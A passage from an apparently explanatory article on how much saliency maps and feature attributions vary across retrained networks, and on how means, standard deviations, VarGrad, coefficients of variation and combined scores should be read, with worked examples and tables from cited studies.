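To see what causes the variation, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters per layer, and 20 were trained for each combination. Wider networks had higher ratios, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if many parallel paths average out each other's noise. Deeper networks had lower ratios. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region)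 lowered the ratio sharply.

The best ratios came from simple linear models whose training problem is convex, so different runs cannot end up in separate local minima. Much of the variation in deep networks may therefore come from runs settling in different minima, though the results do not rule out that deep networks amplify small numerical differences.

Fixing the starting weights helped less than the paper's title might suggest. With ResNet18, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and features still appeared in different places from map to map. If the individual maps were about equally large in both ensembles, fixing the starting weights removed only about an eighth of the variance. The rest would come mainly from the order of the training images. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, is consistent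 with this. Starting weights had a stronger effect mainly on tabular data, and the sources differed less on images.

The baseline of 0.694 is higher than the 0.589 in the table, although both are for ResNet18, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Another training recipe gave 0.79. The ratio evidently depends on details of training, so the table is better evidence that the noise is large than of exactly how much the methods differ.

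Averaging reduces this noise. The researchers estimate that a mean over 30 networks has a ratio about 5.5 times that of a single map, which raises the ratio above 1 for every method in the table. They warn that averaging removes only one outside influence. All 30 networks share an architecture and training settings, and any bias these introduce stays in the mean. The limits of the explanation method also remain, such as gradients failing to register a feature whose effect has levelled off.

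### Varying the training data

The training data is another outside influence. Woerl and colleagues held it fixed, but Shaikhina and colleagues trained each model on a different random subset and from a different starting state. They used small neural networks and boosted decision trees on three tabular datasets, including one for predicting income from census data.

On the income data, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as high for inputs on which the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly as for the rest. The variance of integrated gradients was a little over twice as high, and that of SmoothGrad hardly differed between the two groups.

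Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model's SHAP values for an input add up to its prediction minus its average output. If predictions differ widely between models, at least some of the attributions usually have to differ too. The mean map still explains the averaged prediction exactly, but an ensemble trained on other subsets could easily produce a different mean map. The researchers advise against using feature-importance scores for inputs on which a model is uncertain, or at least recommend showing the uncertainty of the scores.

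### Transformers

Woerl and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Most later measurements on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, were made on text classifiers that are small by current standards. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) further trained CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news from opinion using 8,000 press articles. They repeated the training 200 times, changing only the random seed, and explained the results with layer-wise relevance propagation.

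The models' accuracies ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. For two short texts that all the models classified the same way, the typical correlation between maps was 0.15 for one and 0.39 for the other. In one news article, the maps from two models emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the map from a third emphasised words for political parties, the government and the European Union. All the models started from the same pretrained language model, so this variation arose in the brief final stage of training.

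Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, computed a different signal-to-noise ratio from 100 of these models. They divided the variance of the mean attributions across words by the average variance across models, and got about 0.25. Because this is a ratio of variances, its square root, 0.5, is the better comparison with Woerl and colleagues' figures, and it is in the same range as theirs for input gradients.

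They also found that the mean map became flatter as they added models, and took this as a sign that the combined explanation was less informative. A simpler explanation is that the flatter map may just contain less noise. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) points out that the ratio counts errors in the estimated mean as signal. With a true ratio of 0.25, the variance between words would be five times its true value in a single map, 1.4 times in the mean of ten maps, and 1.04 times in the mean of a hundred.

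The 2025 paper proposes correlating each map with a mean of other models' maps. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used this measure on several tasks, training 200 models for each. Correlations with a mean are higher than correlations between two single maps, so the 0.15 and 0.39 above would become roughly 0.39 and 0.63 on this measure.

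In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the models had to identify which name was present. The correlation was close to 1, since all the models relied on the name. In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. A map cannot highlight a missing word, and the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. On real texts, maps were more stable when the models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they separated news from opinion, perhaps because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. A mean map therefore represents the individual models best when a few features determine the class.

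For transformers too, how much the maps agree across models depends on the explanation method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT language models pretrained from different starting weights. Gradient-based maps agreed less across these models than maps from ALTI, which tracks how each layer mixes information from different words.

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied a related kind of map for vision transformers. They applied a classifier's final layer to the internal representation of each image patch to see how strongly the patch indicated the correct class. In small models trained on artificial images, changing the seed could invert the map, so that the background scored higher than the object. They also proved that a toy transformer can produce either a normal or an inverted map while giving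 identical outputs.

These patch scores are not attributions, and models that give the same output for every input must also have the same input gradients and exact SHAP values. But a mean over maps of both kinds would be close to blank, even if each map clearly separated the object from the background.

### When positive and negative attributions cancel

With a linear method, the near-zero mean of feature D in the four-feature example correctly describes the averaged model, in which the members' responses to D offset each other, but it describes each individual member poorly. In the first network, for instance, D has a higher attribution than A.

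Cancellation can be useful. In the earlier example of two housing columns that are always equal, suppose the price rises by 1 for each unit increase in their shared value. One network might give the columns weights of 3 and −2, and another −2 and 3. Both predict the same prices, and the mean weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are a more sensible summary than either network's weights, even though they resemble neither. In Woerl and colleagues' experiments, the overall magnitude of the mean map fell as they added networks, which they interpreted as unrelated noise averaging out.

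The trouble is that a mean near zero looks the same whether strong effects have cancelled or only noise has.

### Why averaging absolute values creates false importance

The obvious remedy is to average the absolute values. This gives D a mean of 0.70, close to the 0.80 of A and B, and leaves C at 0.02. But absolute values cannot cancel, so noise accumulates in the mean. If a feature's attributions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, their expected absolute value is:

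E|X| = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80s

Adding more members brings the ordinary mean closer to 0, but the mean absolute value settles at 0.80s. So a feature with no consistent effect can look important only because its attributions vary a lot.

The bias is small for features with a clear signal. If the true mean is 2s, the expected absolute value is about 2.02s. The bias is much larger at the noise levels that Woerl and colleagues measured. A pixel whose true mean is 0.589s would get 0.93s, while a pixel with no signal would get 0.80s. The two pixels would differ by 0.589s in a map of ordinary means, but by only about 0.13s in a map of mean absolute values.

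Taking absolute values can also make a map look more meaningful than it is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The integrated-gradients maps still looked much like the originals, but their signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The multiplier in integrated gradients, x_i − x′_i, can make the outlines of the image visible regardless of what the network has learned. Averaging absolute values would preserve those outlines, while averaging signed values would tend to cancel them.

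If the attribution method is exact, each network does respond to D, and D's score of 0.70 is a fair measure of how strongly a typical network responds. The score doesn't show whether training reliably teaches networks to use D in a particular way, because attributions scattered randomly around zero with D's SD of 0.83 would be expected to give a mean absolute value of about 0.67.

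## What does the standard deviation map show?

Large attributions usually vary by larger amounts than small ones, so a bright spot in the SD map can mark an important feature as easily as one whose importance is uncertain.

### Why the spread grows with the attribution

Suppose the networks in a deep ensemble agree completely on the pattern of a map and differ only in its strength. Network t multiplies a shared map s by its own positive factor c_t, so E(t,i) = c_t × s_i, and:

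mean_i = (average of the factors) × s_i

SD_i = (SD of the factors) × |s_i|

The SD map is then an exact copy of the absolute mean map, apart from its overall brightness.

For example, suppose the five factors are 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which have a mean of 1.0 and an SD of 0.38. If three features have values of 2, 0.5 and −1 in the shared map, their SDs are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.38. The features have the same order and the same signs in all five networks' maps. But the first feature is four times as bright in the SD map as the second, so someone who reads brightness as uncertainty would trust the most important feature least.

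Saliency maps from different networks can differ by a common factor for ordinary reasons. If the undecided and the confident network in the earlier two-class example had identical logit gradients, their probability gradients would still differ a hundredfold at every pixel. SHAP distributes a larger total across the pixels when a network's prediction is more extreme.

Real networks also disagree about individual features. If this disagreement has an SD of d_i for feature i and is unrelated to the common factor, the two sources add up as variances:

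SD_i² = (SD of the factors)² × s_i² + d_i²

Only the first term necessarily grows with the attribution. In the four-feature example, A and B have the same mean, so a common factor can't explain why B's SD is so much larger. Most of B's spread must be real disagreement. An SD map alone doesn't separate the two terms.

### The special case of dropout

With Monte Carlo dropout, the link between spread and importance is even more direct. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. A pixel's gradient is a sum over the active hidden units, and each unit k contributes a path strength a(k,i), the weight from pixel i to the unit times the weight from the unit to the output. If dropout keeps each unit with probability q, independently of the others, then:

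mean_i = q × Σ_k a(k,i)

variance_i = q(1 − q) × Σ_k a(k,i)²

(Most software also divides the surviving signals by q, which rescales the mean and the SD equally.)

If q is 0.5, a pixel with two paths of strength 3 and −3 has a mean of 0 and an SD of 2.1. A pixel with two paths of strength 0.1 each has a mean of 0.1 and an SD of 0.07. Positive and negative paths don't cancel in the SD, so here it measures how strongly the pixel is connected to the output.

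Dropout would give the same SD map even if every training run produced exactly the same weights, so the map does not reflect uncertainty about what the network learned. The formula is exact only for this simple network, but the tendency probably persists in deeper ones, where dropout also removes both strong and weak paths.

### Ranking pixels by their SD

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro test rankings by both SD and mean, highest values first, using insertion and deletion scores, which allows a check of this. If the SD map mainly marked doubtful pixels that mattered little, the SD ranking should do clearly worse than the mean ranking.

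The table gives averages over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the eight of FER+, calculated from the class-by-class results. In each cell, the first number is for ranking by mean and the second is for ranking by SD. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Source of members, method | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | FER+ insertion | FER+ deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
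| Deep ensemble, guided backpropagation | 0.537 / 0.534 | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.296 / 0.301 | 0.333 / 0.324 |
| Deep ensemble, integrated gradients | 0.547 / 0.542 | 0.606 / 0.571 | 0.343 / 0.343 | 0.364 / 0.361 |
| Dropout, guided backpropagation | 0.551 / 0.541 | 0.320 / 0.323 | 0.399 / 0.401 | 0.293 / 0.281 |
| Dropout, integrated gradients | 0.582 / 0.571 | 0.368 / 0.354 | 0.421 / 0.425 | 0.311 / 0.313 |
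| DropConnect, guided backpropagation | 0.585 / 0.562 | 0.310 / 0.310 | 0.209 / 0.210 | 0.256 / 0.254 |
| DropConnect, integrated gradients | 0.594 / 0.575 | 0.365 / 0.345 | 0.305 / 0.299 | 0.239 / 0.244 |
| Flipout, guided backpropagation | 0.586 / 0.557 | 0.301 / 0.299 | 0.328 / 0.325 | 0.271 / 0.274 |
| Flipout, integrated gradients | 0.598 / 0.589 | 0.334 / 0.337 | 0.369 / 0.384 | 0.308 / 0.323 |

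On CIFAR-10, the mean had the better insertion score in all eight combinations, but never by more than 0.03. The SD had the better deletion score in five and tied in one. On FER+, no difference was larger than 0.015, and neither ranking was consistently better. The missing square root in the paper's formula doesn't affect these results, because ranking pixels by variance or by SD gives the same order.

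Similar scores could also mean that neither ranking is informative. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not include a random ranking, which would have settled this, but the insertion and deletion scores allow a rough check. If both used the same filler for missing pixels, a random order would give equal scores on average, because one curve would be the other in reverse. A useful ranking should therefore score higher on insertion than on deletion. With deep ensembles, insertion was lower than deletion on both datasets, so those results are weak evidence that either map found the important pixels.

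The CIFAR-10 results for the other three sources are more convincing. For example, with dropout and guided backpropagation, the insertion score exceeded the deletion score by 0.23 when ranking pixels by mean and by 0.22 when ranking them by SD. The network apparently used the pixels with the highest SDs. This fits the dropout formula, although the scores alone don't prove that the mean and SD maps look alike.

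### Variance as an importance map

Other research uses the spread itself as the importance map. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad computes saliency maps for noisy copies of the input, but it takes their variance at each pixel instead of their mean.

VarGrad first appeared in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper that credits the idea to Jaime Smith. The paper defines the method in two sentences and gives no reason why a variance should indicate importance. Its main subject is whether saliency maps change when a network's weights are randomised.

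VarGrad attracted attention because of a benchmark by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), addresses the worry that a network's output may drop simply because damaged images are unfamiliar:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 90% of them, with the average colour.
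3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. A good map removes the useful information, so accuracy should be low.

They used ResNet-50 and trained five networks for each setting. Besides VarGrad, they tested SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them. Nobody had described this variant in a paper, but it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code. Both methods used 15 noisy copies per image. These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels, with maps based on the input gradient:

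| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Single gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The single gradient did worse than random, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed nearly all the information the new networks could have used. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worst of all on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, where accuracy stayed at 65.0%.

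Part of the difference comes from the signs of the attributions. Ranking pixels by signed attribution puts strongly negative ones last, even though they may be as informative as positive ones. Squaring a single map ranks its pixels by absolute value, and this made the map slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues concluded that this explains only a small part of the gain and left the rest to future work.

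### The mean square

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared perform similarly because of a simple identity. For any set of values:

mean square = squared mean + variance

The identity is exact when the variance is computed by dividing by T. SmoothGrad-Squared is the left-hand side, and VarGrad is the last term. The two maps are almost the same when the squared mean is small, and Hooker and colleagues found that the squared mean seems to be small for many images.

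The identity applies equally to retrained networks. For the four features in the earlier example:

| Feature | Squared mean | Variance | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.640 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| B | 0.640 | 0.452 | 1.092 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| D | 0.0004 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

Like the mean absolute value, the mean square measures how strongly a typical network responds. Nearly all of A's mean square comes from the square of its mean, while nearly all of D's comes from its variance. A map of variances would therefore rank D first and A third, even though only A has a large attribution in every network.

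The variance's share of the mean square depends on the explanation method. When both are summed over the whole map, the share is 1/(1 + R²), where R is Woerl and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio. It is about 74% for the input gradients of retrained ResNet18s on Imagenette and about 15% for their top-layer Grad-CAM maps. An SD map of input gradients therefore largely shows how large the gradients typically are. With Grad-CAM, the typical size of an attribution depends mostly on the mean, so the SD map can differ more from a map of typical size.

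### What VarGrad measures

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, worked out what the variance over noisy copies depends on. They expanded the gradient around the original input x as a Taylor series. The first term is the gradient at x itself, which is the same for every noisy copy and so drops out of the variance. For small noise with standard deviation σ, the leading term that remains is:

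VarGrad_i ≈ σ² × Σ_j (∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j)²

VarGrad thus measures how quickly the gradient for feature i changes as the input moves, not how large that gradient is. For example, the function F = 5a + b² has gradients of 5 for a and 2 for b at a = 1 and b = 1. With σ = 0.1, the VarGrad scores are 0 for a, because the gradient for a never changes, and 0.04 for b. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 25 for a and 4.04 for b. For a linear model, VarGrad is zero everywhere, however much the features matter.

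Seo and colleagues concluded that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. This is true of the formula, but the two can still be related in practice, since a pixel that strongly affects a network may have both a large gradient and a rapidly changing one. Seo and colleagues also conjectured that higher derivatives are connected with sensible explanations, but they could not test this directly because the full series requires too much computation.

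Their proof also assumes a smooth function, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network is constant over small regions and jumps at the boundaries between them. In the one-hidden-layer network above, the gradient jumps when noise switches a unit on or off, by an amount equal to that unit's path strength a(k,i). The noise therefore acts much like dropout, except that it only switches units close to their threshold. In both cases, the variance adds up the squares of path strengths that might have cancelled in the mean. This may explain why a variance map can find important pixels in an image network even though it fails on a linear model.

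### Later tests of VarGrad

Later work casts doubt on how good VarGrad is. Hooker and colleagues' own supplementary results were already less favourable to it. In that test they kept the top 10% of pixels and removed the rest, so higher accuracy is better. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad reached 64.6%, the single gradient 57.5% and VarGrad 55.0%, and the order was the same on Food 101. They considered this test easier and less able to distinguish between methods.

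*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for such contradictions. Replacing pixels with a fixed colour leaves a visible shape, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the class from that shape. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the positions of the pixels that a SmoothGrad map had selected reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. This would lower SmoothGrad's score under ROAR, because accuracy stays high even if the right pixels were removed.

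ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the gap harder to detect. With a fixed colour, the rankings of the methods from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first had a correlation of about zero. With ROAD's filling and retrained networks, the correlation rose to 0.61. Among maps based on integrated gradients, both removal orders then ranked SmoothGrad first, the single map second, SmoothGrad-Squared third and VarGrad last. The results for guided backpropagation are less clear, because the paper lists the VarGrad version of that method among both the best methods and the poor ones.

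*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compares maps with masks of the image regions known to be relevant, so it doesn't need to remove pixels. VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad in this comparison. So the variance does carry information about importance, but VarGrad's large lead in the original benchmark was probably due in large part to how that benchmark tested the maps.

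The same problem is a reason for caution about the insertion and deletion scores in the first table. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these tests can also leak information through the shape of the removed pixels, so it adds ROAD to its evaluation. Comparing mean and SD maps from retrained networks with ROAD would better test whether the two rankings are equivalent.

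### When does a large spread mean doubt?

The two readings arise partly because the methods vary different things. VarGrad's variance describes how one fixed network behaves near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable and as often complementing SmoothGrad. A large variance at a pixel is a reason to doubt that the map would stay the same for a slightly different image, but not that the network uses the pixel.

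With a deep ensemble, the SD measures in absolute terms how much each attribution varies due to uncertainty about which network training will produce. Suppose that median income adds $50,000 to a predicted house price on average, with an SD of $5,000, while the number of households adds $1,000 with an SD of $1,000. The SDs correctly show that retraining might change the income attribution by more dollars. But the SD alone doesn't show whether a feature raises the price at all, which is far more doubtful for the number of households.

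Dropout falls between these cases because some of the spread it produces comes from interrupting strong connections. A bright SD map from dropout is therefore weaker evidence of uncertainty than an equally bright one from retrained networks.

A scatter plot of SD against absolute mean, with one point per feature, helps distinguish importance from disagreement. If the points lie close to a straight line through the origin, the SD map adds almost no information to the mean map. Features with a much higher SD than others at the same absolute mean, such as B compared with A, vary more than the size of their attributions can explain.

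## Should the mean and the spread be combined into one map?

The mean and the spread should usually stay in separate maps, because one number per feature cannot show both how large an attribution is and how much it varies. The coefficient of variation works best as a second map next to the mean map, and only for features whose means are well away from zero. If a task needs a single ranking of features, subtracting part of the standard deviation (SD) from the mean is somewhat better supported by evidence than dividing by the SD, but it improves only slightly on the mean alone.

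### What the CV does well

The main fault of the SD map is that it is bright wherever attributions are large. The CV corrects this by dividing each feature's SD by the size of its mean. In the earlier example of networks whose maps differ only in strength, the CV is 0.38 for all three features, which is correct because the networks disagree about each of them to the same relative extent.

The CV is also sensible for the two house-price features. It is 0.1 for median income and 1 for the number of households, and only the effect of the number of households could easily vanish or reverse after retraining.

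Because the units cancel, the CV also allows comparisons between explanation methods or, as Roddan and colleagues intended, between pixels.

### Means near or below zero

Feature D in the four-feature example has a mean of 0.02, an SD of 0.83 and a CV of about 42. Its attribution in the fifth network is 0.20. If that value were 0.10, the mean would be exactly zero and the CV would be undefined. At 0.05, the CV would be about −83. The SD stays at 0.83 throughout, so the networks disagree by about the same amount even when the CV changes from 42 to −83.

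Such values also make the map hard to read. On a linear colour scale from 0 to 42, feature A (0.04) and feature B (0.94) would have almost the same colour, even though the CV distinguishes them well. A few pixels with means near zero can also dominate the average CV of a whole map, which makes that average unreliable.

A negative mean reverses the scale. If the signs of A's and B's attributions were flipped, their CVs would be −0.04 and −0.94. Because a lower CV is read as more certain, B, the inconsistent feature, would look like the most certain one in the map. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's formula divides by the signed mean, and integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LIME can all give negative attributions.

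Dividing by the absolute mean keeps the coefficient of variation (CV) from being negative, but the CV can still grow without bound as the mean approaches zero. Adding a small constant to the absolute mean prevents this. If a constant of 0.1 is added to the signed mean instead, the CV can grow without bound near a mean of −0.1.

### Adding a constant to every map

A ratio to the mean is meaningful only if zero means "no contribution". If a researcher adds 1 to every attribution in the example, no difference between networks changes and neither does any SD, but all the CVs do:

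| Feature | Original CV | CV after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.016 |
| D | about 42 | 0.82 |

C now has the lowest CV of the four, just below A.

Some methods produce maps with an offset. In a RISE map, a pixel with no influence scores the average class probability over all masks, not zero. If this average is 0.3 for one image and 0.05 for another, and the SD is 0.03 in both, irrelevant pixels have a CV of 0.1 in the first image and 0.6 in the second. Rescaling can also move the zero point. If a researcher subtracts each map's average, the CV becomes very large at pixels of average importance, where the mean is now close to zero.

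### Large and negligible features

As B and C showed, the CV is the same for a feature that decides the output and for one with a millionth of its effect, as long as their relative spread is equal. In a photograph where most pixels hardly matter, most of the CV map therefore shows relative disagreement about negligible attributions.

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* also offers the CV as a way to show the mean and SD in one picture. In an extreme case from that paper, the mean and SD maps of integrated gradients both became almost blank for one image as the researchers randomised more layers of a dropout network. If both shrink by the same factor, the CV does not change, so a CV map would not show that the attributions had almost disappeared.

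One remedy is to display the CV only where the absolute mean exceeds a stated minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the CV map in the example shows A and B and hides C and D. A reader can then compare the two remaining CVs, 0.04 and 0.94, knowing that both features have the same average attribution. But D matters in individual networks, so readers still need the SD map to find features like it.

### Why a low CV coincides with a high mean

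If the SD is 0.1 at every pixel, the networks disagree equally everywhere, but pixels with means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 have CVs of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Each value in the CV map is then 0.1 divided by the mean, so the map adds no information to the mean map.

A low CV can coincide with a high mean even if the networks' attributions vary most at the brightest pixels. Suppose the SD grows with the square root of the mean. A pixel with four times the mean then has twice the SD and half the CV, so it looks more reliable although its attribution varies more. In general, the CV falls as the mean rises whenever the SD grows less than proportionally to the mean.

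Roddan and colleagues found that low CV coincided with high attribution, which shows that the relative spread is smaller in the highlighted areas. But constant background noise would be enough to produce this pattern, so it is little evidence that the highlighted areas are the right ones.

### An upper limit set by the number of members

Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, and researchers often remove the negative values from other maps. The CV then has a maximum that depends on T. If the attributions of a feature add up to S and none is negative, their squares add up to at most S², which happens when one member has the whole total. Therefore:

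SD² = (Σ_t E(t,i)² − S²/T) / (T − 1) ≤ S²/T

The SD is at most S/√T and the mean is S/T, so the CV is at most √T. For example, attributions of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.80, an SD of 1.79 and a CV of 2.24, which is √5. If the SD formula divides by T, the maximum CV is √(T − 1). Roddan and colleagues used that version with ten runs, so the CVs of their Grad-CAM maps cannot exceed 3, the value a pixel reaches when only one run highlights it.

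CVs from ensembles of different sizes are hard to compare. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a network that highlights a certain pixel, always with the same strength, and the other 99 produce networks that give it zero. The CV of the explanation distribution at that pixel is about 10. An ensemble of five would usually contain no network that highlights the pixel, and its CV would be zero divided by zero. If it contained one, the CV would be 2.24.

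### Variance in place of the SD

The 2024 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* omits the square root from the SD formula, as Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro do. Without the square root, the formula gives the variance, and dividing that by the mean gives the index of dispersion, which statisticians use mainly for counts.

For saliency maps, it brings back the problem the CV is supposed to solve. In the example where networks differ only in the strength of their maps, the ratio is 0.29 for the feature with an attribution of 2 and 0.07 for the one with 0.5, although both have the same true CV.

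### The CV and the t-statistic

The t-statistic is a standard measure of whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. It divides the mean by its standard error, which is SD/√T, and so it is the CV in another form:

t_i = mean_i / (SD_i/√T) = √T / CV_i

With five members, a feature passes the usual two-sided test at the 5% level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78.

| Feature | Mean | CV | t | Passes? |
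|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 56.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.38 | No |
| C | 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.83 | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | about 42 | 0.05 | No |

C passes although it hardly matters to any of the networks, and B fails although it has one of the two largest means. The arithmetic is correct, but the test concerns only whether the average attribution over all possible training runs is zero, not how far from zero it is. C's average is probably a little above zero.

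The result also depends on the size of the ensemble. A feature passes if its CV is below about 0.81 with five members, or 2.14 with twenty. If adding fifteen networks left B's mean and SD unchanged, its t would rise to 4.8 and it would pass easily. With enough members, almost any feature whose true mean isn't exactly zero will pass, so a significance map from a large ensemble may highlight nearly every feature.

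The test is nearly meaningless for attributions that are never negative, because the true mean can be zero only if the feature scores zero in every possible network. The CV also cannot exceed √T, so t cannot be less than 1. Testing every pixel of an image can also produce many false positives. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 would pass at the 5% level by chance even if every true mean were zero.

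Testing against the smallest attribution that would matter is more useful. If that is 0.1, the t-statistics for the difference from 0.1 are about 49 for A, 2.1 for B, −11 for C and −0.2 for D. A is clearly above the minimum, C is clearly below it, and five networks are too few to decide about B and D. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents results in a similar way, using a map for an image classifier explained with LIME that marks regions as significantly important, significantly unimportant or undecided.

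### Dividing the mean by the SD

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations*, combined the maps of several explanation methods for one network. Besides the plain mean, they proposed a score that favours pixels on which the methods agree:

score_i = mean_i / (SD_i + c)

Without the constant c, this is the inverse of the CV, or the signal-to-noise ratio of a single feature. It behaves better than the CV because a mean near zero gives a score near zero, and features that consistently lower the output fall at the negative end of the scale instead of being mixed in with the reliable ones. But the score becomes very large where the SD is close to zero, and it still ranks C above B.

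A large enough constant solves both problems. Rieger and Hansen set it to ten times the average SD, which makes it 4.09 in the four-feature example. A then scores 0.194, B 0.165, C 0.0049 and D 0.0041. This order is sensible, with B still far above C, and A first because its saliency varies little across the networks.

However, because the constant is so large, the score differs little from the mean. The denominator is ten average SDs for a feature with no spread and eleven for a feature with average spread, so at equal means their scores differ by only 10%. This fits the results on five networks, where the score gained between 0 and 0.5 points over the plain mean.

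### Subtracting the SD from the mean

Mahlau and Nolde took their formulas from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or money to test. The search scores each untried setting using its predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction. High uncertainty usually raises the score, because a test would be informative. For saliency maps, Mahlau and Nolde wanted uncertainty to lower the score, since they consider a pixel most important when all the methods agree that it is.

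The simplest of these formulas adds a multiple of the SD to the mean. They made the multiple negative:

score_i = mean_i − 0.5 × SD_i

With the T − 1 formula, the scores are 0.78 for feature A, 0.42 for B, 0.01 for C and −0.40 for D. Unlike Rieger and Hansen's score, this one clearly separates C from D.

Two more formulas treat a pixel's attributions as normally distributed and compare them with a target. Probability of improvement is the chance that a value exceeds the target, and expected improvement also accounts for how far above the target it would be. Contextual improvement sets the target automatically from the variances in the map. Mahlau and Nolde also tested the lower quartile and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns how the maps relate to each other and produces a combined map.

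They used the seven explanation methods on a ResNet18 and averaged the insertion and deletion scores over 2,000 images from each of two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. Before combining the maps, they converted each one to Z-scores by subtracting the mean of its pixel values and dividing by their SD. They tuned the settings on ImageNet and reused them for the traffic signs.

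| Combination | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Traffic signs insertion | Traffic signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Mean divided by SD plus a constant | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Mean minus half an SD | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Expected improvement | 0.3397 | 0.0298 | 0.6681 | 0.0673 |
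| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |
| Contextual improvement | 0.2646 | 0.0324 | 0.5908 | 0.0827 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.3827 | 0.0301 | 0.6312 | 0.0744 |

Subtracting half an SD from the mean gave the best result in three of the four columns. On ImageNet, it raised the insertion score by 2.3% over the plain mean. The gain was 0.9% on the traffic signs, which are the fairer test because the researchers did not tune on them. Mahlau and Nolde report no standard errors, but the improvement on a second dataset makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance alone. Dividing by the SD gained 0.3% on ImageNet and nothing on the traffic signs.

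Probability of improvement and contextual improvement did badly because they give most pixels nearly the same score and highlight only a few. Insertion and deletion scores depend on the order of all the pixels, so such maps score poorly even if a person would find them easy to read.

### Why the best weight in the division was tiny

Mahlau and Nolde added a weight ε on the SD to Rieger and Hansen's formula, making the denominator ε × SD + δ. The best insertion score came from ε = 10⁻⁷. They explain that the useful range differs from the original because the Z-scores put the attributions on a different scale.

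The effect of setting ε to 10⁻⁷ depends on δ, which the paper does not report. Multiplying ε and δ by the same number leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged, so only their ratio matters. If δ was 10⁻⁶, then ε = 10⁻⁷ increases the denominator by 10% at an SD of 1, which is about as strong an effect as in Rieger and Hansen's version. If δ was 1, the SD would have changed almost no ranking. The insertion score differed slightly from that of the plain mean, so δ was probably very small too.

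The SD should still have only a weak influence in a division, because as its weight grows, the ranking approaches that of the mean divided by the SD. That ranking puts weak but consistent pixels like C above strong but inconsistent ones like B.

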